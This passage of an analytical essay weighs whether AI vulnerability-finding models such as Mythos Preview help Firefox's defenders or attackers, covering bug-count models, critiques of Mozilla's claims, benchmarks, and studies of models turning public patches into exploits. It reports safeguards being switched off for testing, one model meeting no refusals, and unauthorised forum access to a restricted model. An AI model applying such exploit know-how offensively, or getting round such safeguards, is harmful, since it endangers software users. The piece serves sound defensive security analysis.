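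### A model with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on defenders finding *nearly all* the bugs. Suppose a program has N vulnerabilities. Attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders find and fix a share *d*. If the two sides search independently, defenders will have fixed the same share of the attackers' bugs as of all the others, so the number that attackers can still use is on average

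N × a × (1 − d)

The numbers below are invented and do not describe Firefox. Discovery is expensive for both sides in the first row and cheap in the others.

| Vulnerabilities in the program | Share attackers find | Share defenders fix | Vulnerabilities attackers can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2% | 10% | 5.4 |
| 300 | 90% | 90% | 27 |
| 300 | 90% | 98% | 5.4 |
| 300 | 90% | 99% | 2.7 |

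When both sides go from finding very little to finding 90%, attackers end up with five times as many usable bugs as before, even though defenders have fixed 270 of the 300. Defenders must fix more than 98% to end up better off than they started. Going from 90% to 99% cuts the number of unfixed bugs from 30 to 3, which matters because attackers who find nearly everything will find most of whatever is left.

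Cheap discovery also makes each fix more useful. In the first row, attackers know about only one bug in 50, so defenders have to fix about 50 bugs to remove one that attackers know about. When attackers find 90% of the bugs, almost every fix removes one they know about. This supports Mozilla's policy of fixing every plausible bug without first checking whether someone could exploit it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe published essentially the same model in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), years before language models could do this work. They assume that the two sides' finds are uncorrelated, that nobody introduces new bugs in the meantime, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of bugs until none are left. If each side finds a share *x* of *N* bugs, attackers hold *N* × *x* × (1 − *x*) usable bugs. With 300 bugs, attackers hold 27 when both sides find 10%, a peak of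 75 when both find half, and 27 again when both find 90%.

Attackers benefit at first because when each side finds only a small share of the bugs, they rarely find the same ones, so most of what attackers find stays secret. The advantage later shifts as defenders miss fewer bugs. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that if tools ever let defenders find large majorities of their vulnerabilities, faster than new ones appear, this "would seem to decisively favor defense". Their argument is the best theoretical support I know of for Holley's claim, and it depends on the same condition about new bugs. It also implies that a tool that finds half the bugs could be worse for defenders than one that finds hardly any.

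An average of 2.7 may still sound comfortable. But if attackers need only one bug, defenders who fix 99% leave them with nothing only about 7% of the time. Gaynor's point about chains makes a large difference here. Suppose that 30 of the 300 bugs are at the sandbox boundary, and that an attack needs one of those plus one of the other 270. At 99% coverage, attackers then have both parts about 22% of the time. At 90% coverage they have both about 94% of the time, so the sandbox does little to make up for patchy bug-fixing in this example. (It treats every bug as usable in an attack, which is much too generous to attackers.)

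Defenders must both find and fix a bug before it counts towards the share *d*. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models discovery and patching as separate stages, with a population of attackers that can grow around each flaw until somebody patches it. In the model, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching, so speeding up discovery alone may not be enough to keep it finite.

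Sistany adds that the unfixed bugs are unlikely to be a random sample. Teams tend to fix easy bugs first, and the harder ones often involve a system's basic design, which can also make them useful to attackers. Sistany admits that the correlation is loose, because some easy fixes close very dangerous holes. But where it holds, the last few per cent of bugs matter even more than the table suggests.

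### If both sides find the same bugs

The table assumes that what attackers find is independent of what defenders find. That was a fair assumption when people did most of the searching. In 2015 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, studied the market for zero-days with researchers from MIT and Harvard. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* puts the overlap between attackers' and defenders' bugs in that study at 9% for young software and 0.8% for mature products. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* concluded that encouraging better discovery tools was a more efficient way to deplete attackers' stocks of zero-days.

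If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they may find many of the same bugs. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected this of highly optimised tools and calculated that it would help defenders. In the extreme case, both sides find exactly the same 270 of the 300 bugs. If the defenders fix them all, attackers are left with none instead of 27, and the other 30 bugs do no harm as long as nobody finds them. Defenders then need to find only the bugs that attackers can find. Anderson's trap no longer applies, because it relied on different testers finding different bugs.

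But overlap doesn't help with bugs that defenders have found but not fixed. If they fix only half of those 270, attackers still have the other 135. Complete overlap is also unlikely, because attackers can use other models, write a different harness or search for longer. Other models found some of Mozilla's April bugs in the same pipeline, though Mythos Preview might have found those too if it had searched the same code.

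Defenders also benefit from getting an AI model before attackers do, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026). The paper models the contest as a race in which each side's AI determines how likely that side is to complete its next step. A defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. Giving both sides the same model at once speeds up both but leaves the defender with more steps, so it doesn't help the defender and can make things worse. A panel of language models estimated the capabilities used in the paper, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

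Landolt and colleagues mention the 271 Firefox bugs as an example of what defenders did with a model before its public release. Most attackers could not use that model. Mozilla's success therefore supports giving defenders a head start more than it supports Holley's broader claim that defenders gain when finding bugs becomes cheap for everyone.

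## The case that the results prove less than was claimed

Restricting a model so that defenders can use it first makes sense only if it can do things that older and cheaper tools can't. Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer who runs the blog flyingpenguin, argues that Mozilla never showed that Mythos Preview can. He accepts that the bugs were real and that fixing them helped. But in *Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?*, written after Mozilla's technical post of 7 May, he complains that Mozilla published the model's findings without comparing them with anything else.

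### The missing comparison

Mozilla attributed its sudden success with AI to better models and a better harness, but Ottenheimer points out that the headline number is attributed only to the model. If both improved at once, the harness might explain much of the rise. Mozilla also wrote that Opus 4.6, running in the same pipeline, had found "an impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities, but didn't say how many. Ottenheimer thinks readers needed that number most, because it would have shown what Mythos Preview added.

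He compares the post to an advertisement in which a sponsored athlete runs a fast mile after drinking Coca-Cola, and nobody times the athlete without it. He wanted Mozilla to run Mythos Preview and its existing tools on the same code, then publish which bugs both found and which only one found. He also worries that if Mozilla and Anthropic get to define good practice, a team that fuzzes its software thoroughly could face a negligence claim for a bug that Anthropic's model might have caught.

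The criticism is fair about Opus 4.6 but weaker about fuzzing, because Mozilla's fuzzers had been running on Firefox for years before Mythos Preview searched it. The fuzzers had missed every long-standing bug the model found, which provides a rough comparison. That comparison is less informative for bugs in recent code, which the fuzzers had had less time to search.

Ottenheimer also reads too much into Mozilla's remark that it is "trivial to swap in different models", which he takes to mean that the pipeline matters and the model doesn't. A model can be easy to replace and still make a big difference, and Mozilla wrote in the same passage that a better model improved every stage of the work. The remark does make the missing comparison harder to excuse, since rerunning Opus 4.6 on the same files should not have been difficult.

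### Why 271 against 22 is not a twelvefold gain

The April coverage encouraged readers to divide 271 by 22, which gives a little over 12. Ottenheimer objected early, in *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, that the two numbers count different things. He relied on the advisory's three credits to Claude, and ruled out the rollup CVEs because they credit only Mozilla's own staff.

He was wrong about the rollups, and the two numbers count roughly the same thing, but nearly everything about how people searched for the bugs was different.

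Outsiders found the 22 bugs in two weeks with a simple setup. Mozilla's engineers know Firefox far better, and they ran many searches in parallel through a pipeline they had already tuned with Opus 4.6. Mozilla did not state the number of runs or the cost in its post. Any model should find more bugs if people use it to search more files or to search the same files more often.

One difference favoured the older model. By the time Mozilla tried Mythos Preview, it had fixed many of the bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, so the new model was searching code that no longer contained some of the easier bugs. The twelvefold figure could therefore understate the gap between the models, but it more likely overstates it because of the extra effort and the better harness.

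The April totals seem easier to compare because they come from one pipeline, but they may still not be a fair test of the models. Mythos Preview accounts for about 308 of the bugs fixed that month and other models for about 37, a ratio of about eight to one. Mozilla didn't say that it gave the models the same files or number of runs, and it would have been strange to give a weaker model equal resources during an emergency. The other models had also been used in February and March, so they may have had fewer bugs left to find.

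### Three claims that are supposed to conflict

Ottenheimer's most ambitious argument is that Mozilla's account depends on three claims, any two of which rule out the third:

1. Mozilla's earlier security work was rigorous.
2. 271 bugs survived it.
3. Mythos Preview was uniquely necessary to find them.

Ottenheimer argues that the 271 bugs do not show a breakthrough in AI, whether or not Mozilla's earlier security work was rigorous. If it was rigorous and still missed these bugs, he says, a concentrated effort with existing tools could have found them, so nobody needed this particular model. If it was rigorous and the model really was necessary, few bugs should have been left, and 271 is far too many. If the earlier work was poor, 271 is no surprise, but in his view Mozilla is presenting years of underinvestment as an AI breakthrough. He sees the same problem in the sudden jump in Mozilla's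 monthly fixes.

The first step seems backwards, because if rigorous work missed 271 bugs, that is some reason to think existing tools could not easily find them. The second step assumes that a new method covers the same code as the old ones. Fuzzers have trouble reaching the boundary between Firefox's sandbox and its parent process, for example, so a tool that can read and test that code might find many bugs there even if Mozilla had fuzzed the rest of Firefox well.

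More importantly, Mozilla never made the third claim. It said in April that elite human researchers could have found all the bugs, and in May it urged other projects to start with whatever modern model they could get. Its position is consistent because people would have needed far more expert time than Mozilla was paying for to find these bugs. Mozilla's earlier work could be rigorous for its budget and still miss hundreds of bugs, as Mozilla had always expected.

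However, this answer weakens the case for restricting Mythos Preview, which was that it is far more capable than other models. If experts could have found all 271 bugs and other models could have found some of them, the findings are good evidence that searching for bugs now takes little effort, but much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview is exceptional.

### Cheaper models on the same bugs

Ottenheimer also ran his own test with cheaper models. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), the test found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents, and two of them matched bugs Mythos Preview had found. He told The Register that the threat from Mythos Preview so far looked like "all marketing and no real results".

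The test is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that conclusion. Nobody can search tens of millions of lines of code for 75 cents, so the models must have looked at only a small part of it. To recognise a match, Ottenheimer needed to know what Mythos Preview had found, and Mozilla had published only twelve of its reports in full. If he chose code near those bugs, he had already done much of the searching for the models. The six unmatched findings may also include false alarms.

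A company called AISLE has done more thorough tests of this kind. It sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in showing that customers don't need Anthropic's model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes tests in which the company gave small, cheap models the relevant code for bugs that Anthropic had shown off at the launch.

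The first bug was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. FreeBSD's file-sharing code copied login data from the network into a 128-byte space without checking that it would fit. All eight models that Fort tried found the mistake, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process). The second was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. This bug is much subtler, because exploiting it requires a number that appears to be both lower than one value and higher than another, which can happen when a subtraction overflows. One small model identified the whole sequence, another identified most of it, and a third classified the code as secure.

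Fort gave the models the function that contained the bug, with some background and in some cases a hint about what to consider, so they did not have to find it among millions of lines of code. He acknowledges that their scores are therefore an upper limit on what they would achieve in an unaided search. Anthropic's figures show how much of the cost lies in the search. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found the OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but they made about a thousand runs, costing just under $20,000 in total, and couldn't know in advance which would succeed.

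False alarms are also a problem. After a reader raised the issue, Fort tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD function. Of the six models he tested three times, only one correctly called the function safe every time, and three never did. A model that flags safe code can look excellent when every function it is given contains a bug, but in a real search almost none do. FreeBSD's core has about 35,000 files, so even one false alarm per hundred files would produce about 350 false reports to check.

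AISLE responded by building a system that deals with both problems. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that gives every file to a cheap model, has the model look for bugs, and then has it argue over each finding for several rounds. When the scanner searched the whole 1,653-line file, five of the six models still found the FreeBSD bug in at least two of three tries. The smallest model had wrongly flagged the repaired function in all three tries with a single prompt, but made that mistake in none of three tries inside the scanner. Fort counted only findings about this particular flaw, so the model may have raised other false alarms in the same file. Because the model hadn't changed, the result is direct evidence that the software around a model can matter a great deal.

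He then ran the scanner on all 35,000 files for ten hours. It produced hundreds of candidate bugs, and AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated most likely to be real. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed in the same part of the system as the famous bug. FreeBSD's security team also began investigating a 26-year-old memory error. All of AISLE's scans and experiments that weekend together cost less than $100.

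Fort's scan shows that a cheap model can find new bugs in important software without being told where to look, but not that it would find as many as Mythos Preview, or the same ones. Fort says the scanner would probably miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system has found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent rerun of the scanner on about 50 files with two small open models. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD bug at first, though a second run cast doubt on that. AISLE has since claimed in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that it matches Mythos at finding zero-days with widely available models. That claim covers a whole commercial system, so it doesn't show how good the models are by themselves.

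### What the Firefox exploit test measured

Ottenheimer also challenged the finding of 181 working exploits, which had made the launch of Mythos Preview so alarming. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, he argues that the finding is discredited by a close reading of the model's system card, the report of test results that Anthropic published with it.

According to the card, Anthropic took 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and gave each model five attempts starting from each group, or 250 in all. To succeed fully, a model had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which JavaScript in a web page can't normally do. It got half marks for a crash it could partly control. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine running by itself, without the browser's sandbox and other defences.

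Mythos Preview succeeded fully in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4%). Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different crash. Anthropic noticed this and repeated the test without those two bugs. The card gives the percentages only in charts, which the web page *Firefox 147* transcribes.

| Model | Full success, all crashes | Full or partial success, all crashes | Full success, two bugs removed | Full or partial success, two bugs removed |
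|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

Ottenheimer considers the fall from 72.4% to 4.4% decisive. He says it leaves Mythos Preview "NOT distinguishable" from Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model, within any reasonable margin of error. He adds that Sonnet could already pick out the two best bugs and only lacked the skill to exploit them.

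He is right about the setup, and right that people misread the number. The 181 are successful attempts, and most repeat the same two attacks, so "181 exploits" makes the result sound larger than it was. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview turned four different bugs into full control, while Opus 4.6 did so with only one, and unreliably.

But the table doesn't support his claim about Sonnet. If Anthropic again made 250 attempts, as the percentages suggest, Mythos Preview succeeded fully 11 times and Sonnet twice. Two equally able models would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time if the attempts were independent, though they aren't quite independent because several probably used the same bug. The gap in the last column is much larger, about 213 attempts against 30. With the two best bugs gone, Mythos Preview still got at least partial control almost every time but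 usually couldn't get any further. Anthropic didn't report how many of the remaining crashes a skilled human could exploit, so its full success rate of 4.4% might be poor or close to the maximum.

Ottenheimer is also too sure about Sonnet's ability to choose bugs. Anthropic suggested this ability as a guess, after looking at a few transcripts, to explain why Sonnet did better without the two bugs. The step he dismisses as "mechanical follow-through" turns a crash into an attack. A model that picks the best two of 50 crashes and exploits them nearly every time would be very useful to an attacker.

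The test gave the models their bugs and measured only what they did with them. Readers were therefore wrong to take the 181 as evidence that Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding flaws, or the 4.4% as evidence that it isn't. Anthropic still uses the test to compare newer models, and its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists it among the tests on which that model beats Claude Opus 5.

### One vulnerability in curl

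The best-known disappointing result came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a small data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed up and waited for weeks, then accepted when someone who already had access offered to run the scan for him.

Stenberg received the report on 6 May and described it in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". He found the word "confirmed" amusing, as only the AI had confirmed them. After several hours, curl's security team agreed with one of the five and rated it low in severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation describes, and the team decided that the fifth was "just a bug". The report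 also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, which were well explained and included barely any false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more problems in curl than earlier tools had, or more advanced ones, though he allowed that it might be a little better than those tools, or much better on other code. He does think all modern models are now good at finding bugs. Other AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months.

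In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg mentions that many people explained the result differently, saying that curl is one of the most scrutinised programs there is. The AI-written report had already included the same explanation, in a note that new findings in the most heavily used parts were unlikely. Stenberg's own account partly supports this. Earlier AI tools had already found the easier bugs, and he says that each round of fixes makes new ones harder to find. His scan could only find bugs left after months of work with other tools, so it can't show how well Mythos Preview would have done if it had gone first.

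The contrast with Firefox also looks sharper than it is because Firefox is much larger than curl. Mythos Preview found one vulnerability in curl's 178,000 lines. If Firefox has about 30 million lines, its 271 vulnerabilities amount to about one per 110,000 lines. These rates are close, although Mozilla searched only selected files and rated all but 11 of its bugs above the lowest severity category. Mozilla also counts memory errors without proving that anyone could exploit them, whereas curl's team rejected four of five findings after investigating them.

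In October, however, Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl's next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward. Some may have been in code added since May, and people may have found others with newer models. But if even a few were already there in May, the scan missed them, and good testing can't fully explain why its list was so short.

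The scan's method may be another reason. The report describes a "hand-driven analysis" in which several copies of the model read files in parallel and rechecked each suspected bug against the source, whereas Mozilla's pipeline requires a working test. A harness like Mozilla's might have found more in curl, but it probably wouldn't have removed the three false alarms, because those depended on what curl's developers had promised users, which a crash couldn't settle. Stenberg limited his judgement to "this setup". The scan is fair evidence that access to Mythos Preview doesn't guarantee results like Mozilla's, but it can't show whether the model, the harness or the code made the difference.

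### Tests that treat the models equally

Anthropic published some comparisons that hold more factors constant, though not on current Firefox code. The most useful one here covers about a thousand open-source projects that developers regularly fuzz. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 starting points and graded the worst crash it produced, from tier 1 for a basic crash to tier 5 for complete control over what the program does next.

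Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the first two tiers, a handful in the next two, and ten at tier 5. If the older models' tier 1 and tier 2 results don't overlap, each had about 250 to 275 crashes in those tiers. Mythos Preview had a little more than twice as many, which is a real improvement but far less than twelvefold. The difference is much greater at the top of the scale, which the older models never reached.

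The system card also reports that Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on CyberGym, the benchmark of known vulnerabilities, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6 and 0.65 for Sonnet 4.6. Ottenheimer calls the benchmark an open-book exam, which is fair, because telling a model what kind of flaw to look for removes much of the work of finding it.

Ottenheimer notes that Mythos Preview's list price is five times that of Opus 4.6. If it finds about twice as many crashes per run and uses a similar number of tokens, a team with a fixed budget might find more bugs by running the older model five times, unless the repeated runs mostly find the same ones. The published results don't show which model finds more bugs for the same money, and for most software projects that matters more than which finds more in a single run.

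The evidence for Mythos Preview is stronger on exploits, and it involves people outside Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two new academic benchmarks. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 old bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and gives every model the same harness. Using that harness, Mythos Preview got full control of the engine's process on 21 of the bugs, and no other model did so on any. One other model managed two, but only with its developer's private harness, so the choice of model made more difference here than the harness.

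The second benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 known vulnerabilities, and each model had two hours per task. Mythos Preview succeeded using the intended bug in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but the academics who built ExploitBench checked the results. Two lucky bugs are unlikely to explain these figures. A June 2026 study of published patches also found that Mythos built more exploits than other models.

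A reader of Ottenheimer's blog also objected, citing tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Ottenheimer replied that he had never denied the model was an improvement, but that improvement on undefended targets falls far short of making it "too dangerous to release". He quoted the institute's statement that it couldn't be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems. This is a better and more modest position than "no real results".

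The two sides agree about more than their tone suggests. Carlini and colleagues told defenders without access to use existing models, and said that Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked. Phil Venables, a veteran security executive, likewise said in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that companies that couldn't get Mythos ran other models on their code and "found a ton of vulnerabilities". By late June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap. He was writing about newer models, so even if he is right, Mythos Preview may still have had a lead in April. Its clearest lead was in writing exploits, which Mozilla didn't ask it to do and which defenders need much less than attackers do.

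### How to separate the model from the harness

Grinstead, who worked with both the model and the harness, estimates that they deserve about equal credit, but it is hard to say exactly what that means. A harness that tests every suspicion helps little if the model can't form good ones, and a good model may produce many untested guesses if it has no way to run tests. Each probably multiplies the other's effect, in which case the credit can't be divided into separate shares.

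The obvious experiment is to run an older and a newer model, each in both a simple harness and a better one. The numbers below are invented.

| | Simple harness | Mozilla's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 10 bugs | 40 bugs |
| Mythos Preview | 30 bugs | 120 bugs |

In this example the pipeline multiplies the number of bugs by four and the new model multiplies it by three. Someone who saw only the first 10 and the final 120 would report a twelvefold gain and might attribute all of it to the new model. People did roughly this when they compared 271 with 22. The real table could look very different. For instance, the pipeline might help the weaker model more because it filters out mistakes that the stronger model doesn't make.

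Mozilla could still run this experiment. Firefox 149 contains the bugs that Mozilla fixed in version 150, and Anthropic had finished both models before those fixes came out, so neither could have learned the answers in training. The engineers would have to cut the models off from the internet, where some of the bug reports are now public. They would choose files at random from the whole browser, including files where Mythos Preview had found nothing, and give each combination the same budget. They could run one version with a fixed budget in dollars and another with a fixed number of runs, since the two might produce different winners. Each combination would need several tries, because AISLE's small models often found a bug in one run and missed it in the next.

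Reviewers who didn't know which model had produced each report would then judge whether the bug was real and how serious it was. Running Mozilla's fuzzers on the same files with the same budget would give Ottenheimer the comparison he asked for. The most useful result would be a list of the bugs each combination found. If Opus 4.6 in Mozilla's pipeline found most of the bugs Mythos Preview did, other projects would know they could start with a model anyone can buy.

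## The case that attackers gain from the delay before users are patched

Mythos Preview's clearest lead over other models was in writing exploits, and an attacker who can write exploits easily may not need to find any bugs. Mozilla's engineers find and fix bugs, then publish the fixes, which reveal where the flaws were. An attacker can use that information against users who haven't yet received the update. Schneier agreed with Mozilla that defenders would win, but only if patches reach users quickly, and the evidence since April suggests that this now means within days or less.

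### How a fix gives away the flaw

A fix usually changes a small part of a program. Anyone can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed and try to work out what was wrong, a technique called patch diffing. This is much easier than looking for an unknown bug, because the fix narrows the search from millions of lines to a handful.

After developers have written and tested a fix, it takes more time to reach users. In *How to fix a bug in a fix*, a post for Google's security research team Project Zero, Silvanovich (2026) notes that some updates also need approval from another company, such as a mobile carrier, and that some take effect only after a restart.

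Outsiders usually see a fix to closed-source software such as Windows only when the update ships, and then only in compiled form, which is hard to read. They can see fixes to open-source software sooner. Mozilla's developers, for example, add fixes to Firefox's public source code before the release that contains them. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, Mozilla describes these changes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaw. But anyone who can recognise a security fix by reading the code can still find it.

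The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and that fix running on users' machines. For Firefox, the first part of the gap lasts until the fix is released, and even careful users of the normal version can't install it before then. The second part lasts until the user installs the update and restarts the browser.

Attackers used to need much of that time to develop exploits. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In 2020 the security company Mandiant looked at 25 N-days and found that 16 had taken attackers a month or more to exploit. Both examples come from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic on 8 June that examines how much of this delay language models remove.

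### Eighteen Firefox patches

Xiao and colleagues chose 18 security patches that Mozilla had shipped for Firefox's JavaScript engine in versions 148 and 149, in February and March. They gave each model the changed code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the patch. They withheld the bug report, the advisory, and the test Mozilla's developers had written to check the patch. The models had no internet access and got three attempts at each patch.

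The first task was to write a proof of concept that crashed the old engine but not the repaired one, to show that the model had found the right bug. Opus 4.5 did this for 2 of the 18 patches, the newer Opus 4.8 for 11, and Mythos Preview for 14. The researchers then gave the best three models 50 attempts at each patch. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 50 attempts for 7 patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only 1.

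The second task was to turn the crashes into exploits. To succeed, a model had to read a secret file, much as in Anthropic's earlier test. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits, Opus 4.8 produced two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each. The other two models produced none.

Mythos Preview produced its first crash after about 12 minutes and its first exploit in just under an hour. All eight exploits took roughly 12 hours. Mozilla released the 18 patches a median of 19 days after the fixes became public. After that first exploit, users would have waited another 18 days for Firefox 148.

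Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* reported that the first exploit came within an hour of the patch becoming available, but that hour was measured from when the researchers started the model. They used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. The times are also the fastest of three attempts at each patch, and the totals seem to apply only if an attacker works on every patch at once. This doesn't affect the conclusion much, because even if a real attacker took ten times as long, most of these exploits would have been ready before the release.

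### Windows, without the source code

Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on 21 vulnerabilities from January and February 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each could let someone with a limited account take over the whole machine. The models worked without source code, using the old and new compiled files, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's public advisories.

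| | Firefox JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| Crashes by Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Crashes by Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Full exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Full exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |

The 18 Windows crashes took Mythos Preview up to six hours and cost about $2,200. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* the slowest took about 5.7 hours. (These times leave out about two hours of preparing the files.)

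Xiao and colleagues compared this with Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating an organisation's computers, which they considered fairly fast. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled machines, and forces a restart only on day 11. An attacker who started when Microsoft published the patches would therefore have all eight exploits on the first day, and more than a week left to use them on some machines. Many organisations are slower. Axios notes that IT teams often test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and that many patches require downtime.

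The results also cast doubt on how organisations decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14, and gained full control with one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. Crashes alone don't prove the ratings wrong, but an administrator who delays a patch because of the flaw's rating is relying on an estimate of what human attackers would bother to do.

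### How far the June study goes

The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine running by itself, so in the real browser an attacker using them would still be confined to the sandbox. An attacker can use the Windows flaws only after getting some code to run on the machine.

The researchers also did part of the attacker's work by picking out the security fixes and telling the models how severe each flaw was. An attacker watching Firefox's source code before a release has to recognise the few useful changes among many ordinary ones, without Mozilla's severity ratings.

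Access to these capabilities was also limited. Anthropic turned off its safeguards when it tested the models it sells, so an ordinary customer could not have got the same results from Opus 4.8 without bypassing the safeguards. In June, Mythos Preview was still available only to selected organisations.

Finally, an attacker with an exploit still has to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that scarce expertise used to limit exploit writing more than any other step. That seems right for attacks on well-maintained software. But their claim that one person can now turn "a month's worth of patches" into exploits in an afternoon is overstated, since Mythos Preview produced exploits for fewer than half of the patches in either test.

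Firefox is an easy case for defenders because it updates itself. Xiao and colleagues chose it partly because of this, reasoning that if the delay before Firefox users are patched is long enough for an attacker to exploit, the delay for most other software must be too.

### What Mozilla said about GLM 5.3

In late October, news outlets reported that Mozilla had found signs that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox patches into attacks. GLM 5.3 is a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

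The reports were based on a blog post by Bobby Holley. According to the Russian news site SecurityLab, Holley wrote that Mozilla had seen signs that GLM 5.3 could make use of some fixes for bugs that stronger models had found earlier. This is a cautious statement about what the model can probably do, not a report that anyone had attacked Firefox users this way. SecurityLab mentions no exploit that Mozilla had built with the model.

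The research group Epoch AI used AI to build some working exploits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with the six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, GLM 5.3 tried to make a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. It could use only information that was public on the day Mozilla released that version. A real attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

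GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest success took 12 hours. According to KIberblick, the researchers first told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, and it did the rest without help, including deciding which changes were security fixes and which flaws to combine.

This answers most of the objections to the June study. GLM 5.3 attacked the whole browser, chose the fixes itself, and is available to everyone. Ament and colleagues encountered no refusals from Z.ai or any other provider of the model. They had described the task as a security exercise, but an attacker could do the same.

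But the published fixes were not enough by themselves. In one attempt, GLM 5.3 used an upcoming fix to gain control of memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other defences kept it from the file. All the attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with a true zero-day, a separate flaw that nobody had published. Epoch reported the zero-day to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

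Ament and colleagues describe only one such flaw, so the successes are probably less independent than "six out of six" suggests. Similarly, most of the 181 exploits in Anthropic's earlier test relied on the same two bugs. The researchers expect the fix to make future attacks of this kind harder. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that GLM 5.3 could break into Firefox in September and October, but weaker evidence that it could do so whenever Mozilla publishes a fix useful to attackers, because it would need another way past the remaining defences each time.

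Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work in total, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal starting from nothing might pay something like $17,000 per version at first, then closer to $1,000 for each new release.

Epoch spent a similar amount trying to attack Google Chrome in the same way and failed. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might have succeeded. Still, the failure suggests that a patch gap doesn't guarantee a working attack, even with a good model and a generous budget. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about how open models will affect the overall balance between attackers and defenders.

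### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic's control over who could use Mythos Preview was imperfect from the start. Bloomberg reported in April that members of an online forum had gained unauthorised access, an awkward failure for a plan that depended on keeping attackers out. However, the group was small, and a company can cut off people who get into a model on its servers, but it cannot take back a model they have already downloaded.

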